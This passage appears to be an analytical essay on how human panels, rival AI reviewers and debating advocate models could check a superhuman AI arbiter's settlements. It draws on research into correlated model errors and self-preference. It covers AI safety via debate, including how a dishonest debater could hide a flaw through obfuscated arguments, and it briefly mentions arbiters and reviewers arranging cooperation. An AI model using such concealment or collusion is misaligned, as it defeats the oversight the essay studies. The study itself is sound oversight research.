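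The arbiter could write an explanation that people find easy to read but that may leave out what determined the result, so a panel could approve the explanation without having reviewed the actual reasoning. The panel might learn more by experimenting with the settlement. Schut and colleagues suggest letting chess players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero responds. A panel could likewise change one input at a time and have the arbiter recompute the settlement. If lowering B's disagreement point to 30 raised A's share from 40 to 45, the panel would know to examine the estimate of B's disagreement point. The panel would still depend on the arbiter to run the test honestly.

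Some courts already limit this kind of help. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) describes guidelines that Quebec's courts adopted after a judge's decision was found to cite fake cases. Judges may use AI to find information in a specified set of sources and to revise or translate text they have written, but not to analyse facts, assess evidence or draft reasons. A panel under the same rules could use AI to search ten thousand pages, but not to decide which page mattered most to the settlement.

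### How people review algorithms in practice

Being able to follow the arbiter's reasoning helps little if reviewers don't use that ability to check it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, affects experts as well as beginners. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 80% and 20% correctly. Many of them would probably have classified the scans they got wrong correctly without a suggestion.

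People also make the opposite mistake. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random. That is close to what the objection to human panels predicts, though the algorithm was far from superhuman. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and the evidence suggests that they made more use of relevant information it lacked. A panel's advantage may therefore lie in gathering facts the arbiter doesn't have rather than in second-guessing its reading of the file.

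In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies of this kind and argued that people cannot do the oversight work assigned to them. The policies may do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before it uses the algorithm. For an arbiter, this would mean testing the panel on settlements with known errors before anyone relied on it for appeals.

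Green's critique mostly concerns officials who handle a stream of routine decisions. An appeal panel has some advantages over them, because a party has already complained, has usually named a fault, and is waiting for an answer. Panel members could also limit automation bias by reading B's letter and writing down their own estimate of B's disagreement point before they see the arbiter's figure. This takes little extra work when the dispute is about one number, but it is unworkable for thousands of linked terms.

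### The AAA's AI Arbitrator

The AI Arbitrator, from the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and its international division, the ICDR, is the closest working example of an arbitration system in which people review an AI's decisions. It drafts awards in construction disputes if both parties agree to use it. The lawyers Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler, writing in Law360 (2025), report that the AAA trained it on about 1,400 documents-only construction cases and refined it with expert-labelled examples.

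A case starts with written claims and evidence. The system summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties can correct the summaries. The American Arbitration Association explains that the system then identifies the main issues and prepares an account of the case with a timeline, which the parties can comment on. Next it writes an analysis of each issue and drafts an award for the human arbitrator.

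The human arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary. The system picks the arbitrator from the AAA's list, and either party can reject the choice. But the same article reports that the AAA had published no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must review the submissions and the draft, and it raises concerns about what will happen once large numbers of cases make the work routine.

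The claimant's $2,500 fee covers both administration and the human arbitrator, so it gives a rough idea of how much time the arbitrator has. If the whole sum went to an arbitrator who charged $400 an hour, it would buy about six hours. That may be plenty for a small dispute over an unpaid invoice, but it would not be enough to redo the analysis in a difficult case. The AAA also promotes the system partly on cost savings of 35% or more.

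The parties can't easily judge how thoroughly the human arbitrator reviewed the AI's draft. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* says that the parties do not see the draft. They therefore cannot compare it with the final award to learn whether the arbitrator rewrote the reasoning or made only trivial edits. The AAA's explanations also give no figures for how often arbitrators change a draft or how long they spend on one. A high rate of unchanged drafts could mean either that the drafts were good or that the arbitrators were inattentive. Planting errors in some drafts would help to distinguish the two.

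Bates and Torres-Fowler expect legal challenges over, among other things, whether the human arbitrator exercised independent judgment. American courts have not yet decided this. Mondaq's *From Algorithms to Awards* describes *LaPaglia v. Valve*, in which a party tried to overturn an award, arguing that the arbitrator had outsourced the decision to AI. The court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction.

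The AAA's design also differs from an appeal because its arbitrator reviews every case before the award is issued, whether or not anyone has complained, and starts from an AI-written summary of the issues. An appeal panel would see fewer cases and could start from A's complaint. The AAA's system will eventually produce useful evidence on whether people correct AI drafts, but its disputes are easier and its AI is weaker than those considered here.

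### Legitimacy and accountability

Another argument for human panels does not depend on their accuracy. A losing party may accept a settlement from people it believes have the right to decide, but refuse a better one from a machine. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI system could face a crisis of legitimacy, because people also care whether it has the right to decide and whether they can understand its reasons. Its example is social media platforms, which lost public trust even though they gave far more people a way to speak.

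The same paper questions whether adding a court-like body is enough. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content, can make those decisions look less arbitrary, but it can't justify Meta's having so much power over speech. When two firms choose their arbiter by contract, their agreement is a simple justification for its power over them. That justification is much weaker when a consumer accepted the arbiter in a company's standard terms, and a human panel appointed by the same company would do little to strengthen it.

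European law gives some people a right to a human reviewer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. If such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it or the person consented, that person can demand human intervention, state a view and contest the result. The right belongs to individuals, so firm A could not invoke it. Under guidance from the European data protection authorities, human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. Competence is the harder requirement to meet when the arbiter is superhuman.

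Evans argues that US courts can't confirm an award made by AI alone, which would give parties a practical reason to involve people. In *The Journal of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & Law*, Evans says the human arbitrator must have the time, expertise and information to evaluate the AI's analysis, the power to reject it, and personal responsibility for the award. In Evans's view, someone who only looks for obvious errors is not acting as an arbitrator. Evans thinks the AAA's system meets these requirements. David Horton, another legal scholar, also reads the Act as covering only human arbitrators, but argues that this leaves each state free to decide whether to allow AI ones. Dimitrios Ioannidis disagrees that the Act covers only humans and argues that federal law does not prohibit AI arbitrators.

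Evans's test conflicts with the case for deferential review. If the arbiter is right 98% of the time and the panel 80%, the panel does best to defer unless it can point to a specific fault. But a panel that defers this much might be too passive to meet Evans's test, and if it substituted its own judgment more freely, it would overturn correct settlements more often. Parties might then have to choose between a more accurate settlement and one that a court will enforce as an award.

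*How AI Can Learn From the Law*, by Glenn Cohen and colleagues, proposes that an algorithm make the first decision in every case and that human experts review only the few that someone appeals. The paper draws mainly on medicine, including organ allocation and fertility care. It argues that human reviewers can add moral or legal reasoning and consider facts that are hard to quantify, while automation keeps most decisions fast.

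This makes better use of the panel's time. If the parties appeal 50 settlements in 1,000, a panel with a fixed number of hours can spend twenty times as long on each as it could if it reviewed them all. However, an arbiter that can read letters and interview the parties would miss fewer of the facts that human reviewers are supposed to add. Under Evans's reading of American law, a court also could not confirm the 950 unappealed settlements as awards, because no human would have decided them.

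Accountability is the other reason to want a person's name on the decision. Evans argues that when a human arbitrator signs an award, someone takes responsibility for it, and others can examine that person's reasoning and hold them to account for misconduct. The obvious reply is that a signature adds nothing if the signer did not understand the settlement, because nobody can fairly blame three panel members for missing an error that no person could have found. Their names may even weaken accountability if they draw attention away from the company that built the arbiter or the institution that chose it.

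The reply is right about signatures that cover the whole settlement, but a panel could limit its signature to what it had checked. In firm A's case, it might certify that B's letter was genuine, that the offer in it was 30 units, not 40, and that the arbiter had applied the agreed formula, while stating that it had not assessed the forecasts. Its members could properly answer for those findings, and the arbiter's developer or operator would remain answerable for the rest. Firm A might find this limited certificate less reassuring than a full endorsement, so the panel would lose some of the legitimacy that makes human panels attractive.

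## Rival AI reviewers: whether a second system repeats the first one's errors

A rival AI reviewer avoids the main weakness of a human panel, because it can be roughly as good at the task as the arbiter. It could recompute a settlement with ten thousand linked terms overnight, and nobody would have to make the arbiter's reasoning understandable to people.

The rival may make the same mistake A is appealing. Suppose both systems learned from the same business records, and those records overstate how easily firms like B find another partner. Both would put B's disagreement point at 40 instead of 30. The rival would then reject A's appeal, and its agreement would look like independent confirmation of the arbiter's figure.

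### How correlation weakens a second opinion

Suppose the arbiter and the reviewer each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly with probability p. If their errors are independent, both are wrong with probability p². If their errors have correlation r, the probability is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

At r = 0 the errors are independent, and at r = 1 the reviewer is wrong exactly when the arbiter is. Dividing the probability that both are wrong by p gives the share of the arbiter's wrong answers where the reviewer is also wrong, which is p + r(1 − p). With p = 0.1, this share rises from 10% at r = 0 to 55% at r = 0.5. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions when each system gets 100 wrong.

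| Error correlation | Arbiter's errors that the reviewer repeats | Arbiter's errors that the reviewer disputes | Correct answers that the reviewer disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 82 | 18 | 18 |

The last two columns are equal because the two systems are equally accurate. When they disagree, each is right half the time, so a reviewer that always substituted its own answer would make one false reversal for every error it corrected. A disagreement is still useful because it raises the chance that the arbiter is wrong from 10% to 50% and shows where to look for outside evidence.

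A reviewer's agreement is weaker evidence that the arbiter is right when their errors are correlated. If each system is wrong on 10% of questions, agreement lowers the chance that the arbiter is wrong to about 1% when errors are independent, but only to 6% when r = 0.5. Correlation also accounts for a larger share of the errors the reviewer misses as the systems improve. If each is wrong on 1% of questions, an independent reviewer would repeat 1% of the arbiter's errors, while a reviewer with r = 0.5 would repeat about half of them.

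Adding more reviewers helps less than one might expect. If every pair in a panel of n reviewers has error correlation r, the effective number of independent reviewers is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine reviewers at r = 0.5 count as 9/5, or 1.8, independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers could never raise the effective number above 1/r, which is 2 here. The formula compares the variance of the panel's average error with what it would be if the reviewers were independent. It doesn't directly predict how often a majority vote will be right.

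### How often today's models err together

The largest measurements of shared errors come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 of them, mostly through multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have agreed 33% of the time.

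The 60% figure measures how often two models' wrong answers match when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, so it is not a value of r. Two unrelated systems could also choose the same wrong option because it is tempting. More worryingly, accurate models matched each other more often, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers. On this leaderboard, having the same developer raised the match rate by about 2 percentage points, while one standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model raised it by about 5.

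Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is needed because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

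*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) later estimated r itself. Recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI chose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with trusted labels. They were right about 92% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, each model would repeat about 60% of another's errors, and the three together count as 1.4 independent judges.

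Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected from nine independent judges. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. The corresponding effective number for human annotators was 5.8, which favours human panels, but the comparison may overstate their advantage because the annotators' majority vote defined the right answer.

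Small models show the same pattern. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (*SLMJURY*, 2026) gave 16 small models a question, a reference answer and a student's solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. They then formed all ten possible three-member panels from the five best judges. The panels scored between 88.82% and 89.61%, and the best panel beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. All five judges came from two model families, so a more varied panel might have gained more.

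A different design doesn't guarantee different errors either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. All four graded essays, chatbot replies and similar material against a list of criteria, and the researchers compared the grades with human ratings. On the 84 graded-scale items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 242 of the language models' 252 verdicts (96.0%) repeated its wrong answer. Independent errors would have produced a 50.3% match, which is high because it allows for general habits, such as marking everything a level too low. For a second classifier, from another company, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

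Some of those answers may have been wrongly marked as errors. On items rated by several people, the raters had disagreed among themselves on 62 of Jev's 72 confident mistakes. The other studies may have the same problem, because a faulty answer key marks good systems wrong on the same items. If two independent judges are each wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions, and 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, the judges' measured errors will have a correlation of about 0.33. That could explain part of the 0.56 correlation that Hossain and colleagues found, but probably not all of it.

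Other results are more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. How independent this makes the models depends on how often they err. If overlap means the share of two models' combined errors that both make, independent models would overlap by about 5% if each were wrong on 10% of items, and by about 18% if each were wrong on 30%.

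A correlated second opinion can also be better than none. On all seven benchmarks in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement among models from different families identified correct answers better than a single model checking its own answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels. The 21 combinations were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed each of its members.

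### From exam questions to settlements

All these tests use short tasks with an answer key. They are good evidence that systems from different companies share blind spots and that better systems don't automatically share fewer, but they don't give a value of r for settlements. Two systems that each set thousands of numbers will hardly ever produce the same wrong settlement, so counting identical errors would make them look independent. It matters more whether their estimates are wrong in the same direction.

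One data set in Kim and colleagues' study is closer to this. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated some of the same pairs by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. The true figure is probably lower, because any quirk in a human rating appears in both models' deviations.

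The 0.65 figure can still be applied to firm A's appeal. Suppose the arbiter misjudged B's prospects and put B's disagreement point 10 units too high. If the reviewer's errors are as large as the arbiter's on average, its estimate of that point will typically be 6.5 units too high, at 36.5. Replacing the arbiter's figure with the reviewer's would raise A's share from 40 to 41.75, when A should have 45, so A would win the appeal but recover about a third of its loss.

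Nobody knows whether the correlation between AI systems' errors would keep rising among superhuman systems. Today's models learn largely from the same human writing, which gives them a common source of error. A system that learned to settle disputes mainly by simulating negotiations would depend less on that writing, but two systems that used the same simulator would share its faults.

### Same file, different winner

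Models can also disagree a good deal about who should win. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes a test on 99 real disputes between customers and Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. The customers complained of unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges. Human jurors had already decided the cases through Kleros, a platform that draws panels of online jurors at random. The researchers gave two language models the same files and rules as the jurors.

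ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the consumer in 3 cases. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14, which was closer to the jurors' results. The researchers then ran the cases through Opus 4.8, the next version of Claude. It decided 11 of them differently, 10 in the company's favour, which left the consumer with 5 wins. If each change had been equally likely to favour either side, a split as lopsided as 10 to 1 would occur only about once in 85 tries.

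The models' written reasons suggest that the newer version applied the burden of proof more strictly. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. The older version treated this as a strong sign of fraud. The newer version agreed that Lemon's defence was weak but held that the customer still had to prove the claim.

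These results are compatible with shared blind spots. ChatGPT and the older Claude must both have ruled for the company in at least 82 of the 99 cases. If Lemon had left a damaging log out of some of those files, neither model could have detected the omission, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation. Systems can differ in how readily they favour one kind of party or demand proof, and still accept the same false document.

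Disagreement also need not reveal an error. The two versions of Claude read the card dispute similarly but disagreed about the burden of proof. The experiment can't show which was right because it had only the jurors' decisions and no answer key. A contract could settle the burden of proof in advance by stating who must prove what and how convincingly.

If the contract doesn't specify who must prove a disputed figure, the choice of reviewer may determine the result. Suppose the evidence on B's disagreement point is weak. A reviewer that requires A to prove the figure was only 30 will give A 40 units, while one that requires B to prove it was 40 will give A 45. A company that writes its own standard terms could test several models on old disputes and name the one that suits it. Even an honest choice can become outdated, because the developer may replace the model during the contract.

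The article recommends disclosing the model and its version, letting parties challenge it, and using panels of several models, perhaps drawn at random. Its three authors are the founder and chief executive of Kleros, its research director and a member of its supervisory board, so they have an interest in a remedy that resembles their own product. That is a reason to look for independent support before adopting the remedy, though not to doubt the counts, and the authors have made the data available.

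### When the rival is the weaker system

The discussion so far has assumed that the reviewer is as good as the arbiter. It may well be worse, for example because the best available system is already the arbiter. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the standard for grading other models. Each model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked them wrong whenever they were right and it was not.

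This could mislead an institution that used the reviewer to audit the arbiter. In the earlier example, where the arbiter was right 98% of the time and the reviewer 80%, they disagreed on about 21% of questions. A reviewer that treated its own answers as correct would report an arbiter error rate of about 21%, when the true rate is 2%. The institution might then replace a good arbiter.

The replacement arbiter might also resemble the reviewer more closely. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, nine judge models all gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family scored a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67%, although the Llama model had scored 51% to the Qwen model's 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test. If an institution let its reviewer help choose the arbiter,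 it could unknowingly increase the correlation between their errors.

A system can also be strong at solving problems and weak at judging other people's work. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, showed models 92 pairs of research proposals in AI safety and asked which proposal experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Two other leading models scored close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

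The test is relevant to appeals about forecasts or fairness, where a reviewer must compare two plausible analyses without an answer key. But it measures agreement with people, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks for disagreeing with them. The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time at first, and 68% after they discussed the proposals in pairs and kept only judgments they felt strongly about. The sample is also small, so each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

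Baig and colleagues found that some models changed their stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points when the researchers swapped the order of two proposals. An appeal institution could easily test for this fault by running each case twice, once with A's documents first and once with B's, and could refuse to rely on a reviewer whose answer depends on the order.

### Making the rival more independent

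At a minimum, an institution should not use the arbiter to review itself. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own as when it came from another model, even though every model started afresh and did not know who had written the answer. Forethought's plan for a deeper automated review would have this problem if the same model did the reviewing.

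Using a different model helps to some extent. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the problems that models reported when they reviewed the same work. Separate sessions of one model shared 52–62% of their findings, while different models shared 37–46%. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

Choosing a reviewer from a different company is weaker protection. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between models from the same provider. Companies may train on the same material or on each other's output. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the training code for the second classifier in their study used an OpenAI model to label artificial examples, and they compared that classifier with judges that included a closely related model. An institution should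 therefore ask what data the reviewer was trained on and which systems labelled that data, though developers often keep this secret.

Another option is a reviewer that is very different and less capable. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones, but the small models were right just 66% of the time. Suppose an arbiter is right on 92% of questions, and so makes 80 errors in 1,000. The formula for correlated errors, adapted to unequal error rates, implies that the small reviewer would dispute 44 of those errors and also about 300 correct answers. A reviewer as accurate as the arbiter, with r = 0.56, would dispute 32 errors and 32 correct answers. The small model would therefore find a few more errors, but it would raise about seven false alarms for every error it found. That might be acceptable if each alarm were easy to check, as with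 a misread letter, but unworkable if each one raised a disputed forecast.

The reviewer can also compute its own settlement before it sees the arbiter's, much as a human panel can write down its own estimate first. This keeps the arbiter's figure from influencing the reviewer's, but it doesn't remove errors the two systems share. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, the same model found largely the same problems when it was given a new context without the original request. Recomputing from the same file also leaves any forged letter in the evidence. The reviewer should therefore be able to gather evidence the arbiter never saw, for example by asking the company that wrote to B what it had offered.

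Planted errors can test both human panels and AI reviewers, and an AI reviewer can take the same test many times. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) suggests running the reviewer at least twice on each known error. Suppose it accepts 20% of the errors on a single run. If its misses are independent between runs, it will accept only 4% of the errors twice, and repeated runs are a cheap way to catch more. If it accepts 18% of the errors twice, it is missing mostly the same ones each time, and more runs will catch few of them. The money is then better spent on a different model family, outside evidence or a checking program.

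Planted errors don't measure how correlated the two systems' mistakes are, though. That requires real cases where the arbiter is known to have erred. If the arbiter is wrong 2% of the time, 1,000 settled cases with known answers would contain only about 20 errors, too few for a precise estimate.

If the institution draws the reviewer at random from an approved pool after A appeals, neither firm can pick a model whose disposition suits it, and the arbiter and reviewer have less opportunity to arrange cooperation in advance. But the result then depends partly on luck. With a pool of the three models from the Kleros experiment, the same 99 consumers would have won 3, 5 or 14 cases, depending on which model was drawn.

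A panel drawn from the pool would make the outcome depend less on luck, but it would not remove a bias that most of its members share. Two strict models would always outvote a lenient one, so whoever approves the pool has much of the power that the parties have lost. The institution could publish how each model decided a fixed set of old disputes, and rerun the set whenever a developer releases a new version. Firms A and B could then see before they sign how often each possible reviewer rules for the party with the burden of proof.

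## Advocate models: how opposed arguments can let a weaker judge check a stronger arbiter

If each party appoints its own advocate model to argue the appeal, nobody has to find a neutral AI system. The judge deciding between them may be far less capable than the arbiter, but the hope is that two capable opponents will narrow the dispute to a point the judge can check.

### Arguing for a party and voting for it

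In existing arbitration, the parties often appoint some of the arbitrators who vote on the outcome. In a typical investment case, the investor and the state each appoint one arbitrator, and a third presides. All three are supposed to be impartial.

*Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent*, by the arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg (2015), restates the results of a survey of about 150 published investment arbitration decisions. Party appointees wrote separate opinions in 34 of them (22%), and in every case the appointee had been chosen by the losing party. If appointees paid no attention to who had chosen them, some should have dissented when the party that chose them won.

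*Dissenting for career advancement* (Peinhardt and Miller, 2026), which covers cases completed by 2022, reports a less extreme result than van den Berg's. In their first dissents, investors' appointees favoured the investor 70% of the time, and states' appointees favoured the state 76% of the time. The difference may come from the sample or from how the researchers classified dissents. Arbitrators who had dissented in favour of one side were also more likely to get later appointments from that side, and less likely to become presidents. These are correlations, but they suggest that arbitrators may benefit from partisanship.

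Such counts can't show whether parties choose sympathetic arbitrators or the appointment itself changes an arbitrator's judgment. *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* (Puig and Strezhnev, 2017) tested the second possibility with an experiment that asked arbitration professionals who should pay the costs of a hypothetical case. Only some participants were told which party had appointed them. Puig reports in Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* that the 266 responses imply that knowing the appointing party made participants about 20 percentage points more likely to shift costs to the other side.

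An institution could avoid telling an AI reviewer which firm had appointed it, though the reviewer might infer this from the file. That would not stop firm A from testing fifty models on old disputes and appointing the one most favourable to firms like itself. If both firms did this and both models voted, the two votes would usually cancel out. The third member would then decide the outcome after private discussions that neither firm could respond to.

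An advocate model can be just as partisan, but it has no vote and the other side hears everything it argues. It also keeps part of what people value in party appointment. Brower's *The Death of the Two Headed Nightingale* defends the parties' right to choose their arbitrators as a source of legitimacy. A party that chose its own advocate would at least know that the advocate had examined the settlement from its side, although Brower wants more than this.

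### Why partisans may find more evidence

The economics paper *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when a decision-maker can rely on people with a stake in the outcome. It assumes that information is verifiable, so a party can withhold a document but can't pass off a false one. The judge may then need to hear from only one party, if the judge is sophisticated and knows what information exists and what the party wants. Suppose the judge knows that B has received a written offer and wants it to look high. If B withholds it, the judge can assume the lowest plausible offer, so B does better to produce it.

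If the judge is less sophisticated or less well informed, competition between the parties does not generally reveal all the relevant information, because both may prefer to withhold some of it. It can do so when their interests are sufficiently opposed, as they are when firms A and B dispute B's disagreement point. A lower figure helps A and a higher one helps B, so one of them will want the judge to see any document that changes the figure.

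A firm can show a document only if it has it. If only B holds the letter that offers 30 units, A's advocate can't produce it, however strong its motive. The appeal therefore needs a rule that lets each advocate demand relevant documents from the other side. It also needs some way to detect forgeries, because the theory assumes there are none.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two partisans may search harder than one neutral investigator. In its model, nobody else can observe how hard an investigator searches, and pay can depend only on the final decision. Suppose one investigator looks for evidence both for and against B's figure of 40. If the investigator finds one strong document on each side, the two cancel out and the settlement stands, just as it would if the investigator had done nothing, so paying for that outcome also rewards not searching. Paying only when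 the settlement changes gives the investigator a reason to stop after finding one document against it, or to hide a second that supports it.

Two advocates don't have this conflict. A's advocate is rewarded if the figure falls, and B's if it stands. Once A's advocate has found a document, B's has more reason to look for an answer to it. A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, allows pay to depend on the information itself and still finds that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

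Developers train AI models with rewards instead of paying them wages, but a neutral model whose reward depended only on the final ruling could learn the same bad habits. The argument is weaker if the institution can log every search a model makes and reward thoroughness directly.

### Debate before a weaker judge

The economic models are about whether the judge receives the evidence. Computer scientists have asked how a judge can decide a question too hard to work out alone. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a training method in which two AI systems argue over an answer in a zero-sum debate and a person picks the winner. The proposal depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues present as a claim to test.

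An opposing advocate can help the judge even when the arbiter cannot offer a certificate. Suppose a settlement contains 30 all-or-nothing terms, such as which firm keeps each patent. There are more than a billion possible packages, and there may be no short proof that the arbiter's package is the best. But if a better one exists, A's advocate can name it, and the judge only has to compare two Nash products. B's advocate might reply that the new package would breach a licence, and A's advocate might answer that the licence has expired. The judge follows this exchange and does not have to check the other packages.

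With enough rounds and perfect play, debate lets a judge with a reasonable amount of time settle any question in a class called PSPACE. These are roughly the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time. Irving and colleagues call this result an analogy, since no real system plays perfectly.

In a small experiment in "AI Safety via Debate," two programs argued about which digit an image showed, and a weak classifier judged between them from the six pixels they revealed. The program arguing for the true digit won 88.9% of the time when its opponent had to name a false digit at the start, but only 74.4% when the opponent could change its answer. This suggests that an appeal institution could usefully require each advocate to state its claim before the argument begins.

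### Checking one step out of a billion

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out how little of a debate the judge has to read. Their method, cross-examination, applies to a computation made of elementary steps that each take two bits and return one.

1. One side writes out the result of every step.
2. The other side either accepts the computation or points to one step whose result does not follow from its inputs.
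3. The judge reads which step it is, then reads that step's two inputs and its result, and checks whether they match.

If the computation has s steps, it takes log₂(s) bits to identify one of them. The judge reads three more bits to check it, so the total is at most

log₂(s) + 3

For a computation of a billion steps, log₂(s) is just under 30, so the judge reads about 33 bits. Doubling the number of steps adds one bit.

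The method works because an answer derived from the given inputs can be wrong only if at least one step is wrong, and a capable opponent can point to that step. If every step is right, any challenge fails at the first check. Under these conditions, the judge neither misses errors nor overturns correct answers.

Suppose the arbiter had correctly recorded B's disagreement point as 30 but made a slip in calculating A's share:

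1. 100 + 20 = 120
2. 120 − 30 = 80
3. 80 ÷ 2 = 40

A's advocate points to the second line. The judge sees that its answer should be 90 and doesn't need to read the other lines. B's advocate can't defend the 40 by correcting the second line, because half of 90 is 45 and the third line would then be false. In practice, B's advocate should write out an error-free calculation before the challenge, so that A can't overturn a correct settlement because of two errors that cancel out in the arbiter's notes.

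The proof assumes that both sides have unlimited computing power and that everyone knows which steps the computation should contain. It also takes the inputs as given. A originally complained that the arbiter had entered 40 instead of 30. Cross-examining the calculation would not expose this, because 120 − 40 is 80 and every line is correct. A's advocate would need evidence about B's letter to win that point.

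A similar limit applies when the arbiter is a neural network. Cross-examination could confirm that the network did its billions of multiplications correctly, but the resulting forecast could still be bad. To challenge the forecast, the advocates need to argue about reasons that the judge can assess.

### When the judge cannot check the step

A judge can sometimes check a step without understanding its subject. If both advocates accept that every licence of a certain type ends when the company is sold, and that a particular licence is of that type, the judge can conclude, without knowing anything else about licences, that a sale would end it. Irving and colleagues give a similar example from advanced mathematics and expect it to leave readers uneasy. One of their worries is that a debater might slip in a statement that sounds logical but hides a flaw, and that the opponent might not point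 it out. Experiments are needed to measure how often this misleads judges.

Some reasoning may not break down into such steps. If the arbiter overestimated B's prospects by rating each of 200 small signs slightly too high, A's advocate might know from past cases that such estimates run high, yet find no single rating worth challenging. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack overconfidence as well as falsehood. That would help only if the judge could tell slight overconfidence from a fair estimate.

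### When neither advocate can find the fault

The original theory of debate assumed the honest side could do an unrealistic amount of work. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions in which the honest side needs only a manageable number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. But a debater has to write out a complete argument in a form that people could judge, and that document could be enormous for a settlement with ten thousand linked terms.

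A debater could save time by dividing a claim into a few parts and expanding only the part its opponent disputes. But this lets a dishonest debater hide a flaw where nobody can find it, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. For example, a dishonest debater could claim that a number hundreds of digits long is prime when it is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater can quickly show that the number is not prime, so at least one of the ten claims must be false. But to identify a false claim, the honest debater would have to find a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Whichever range the honest debater picks, the dishonest debater divides it again.

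B's advocate could defend the 40 in the same way, by basing it on many interdependent market forecasts. A's advocate might know that the forecasts contain an error but be unable to find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that such arguments also arose in earlier debate experiments, without anyone designing them.

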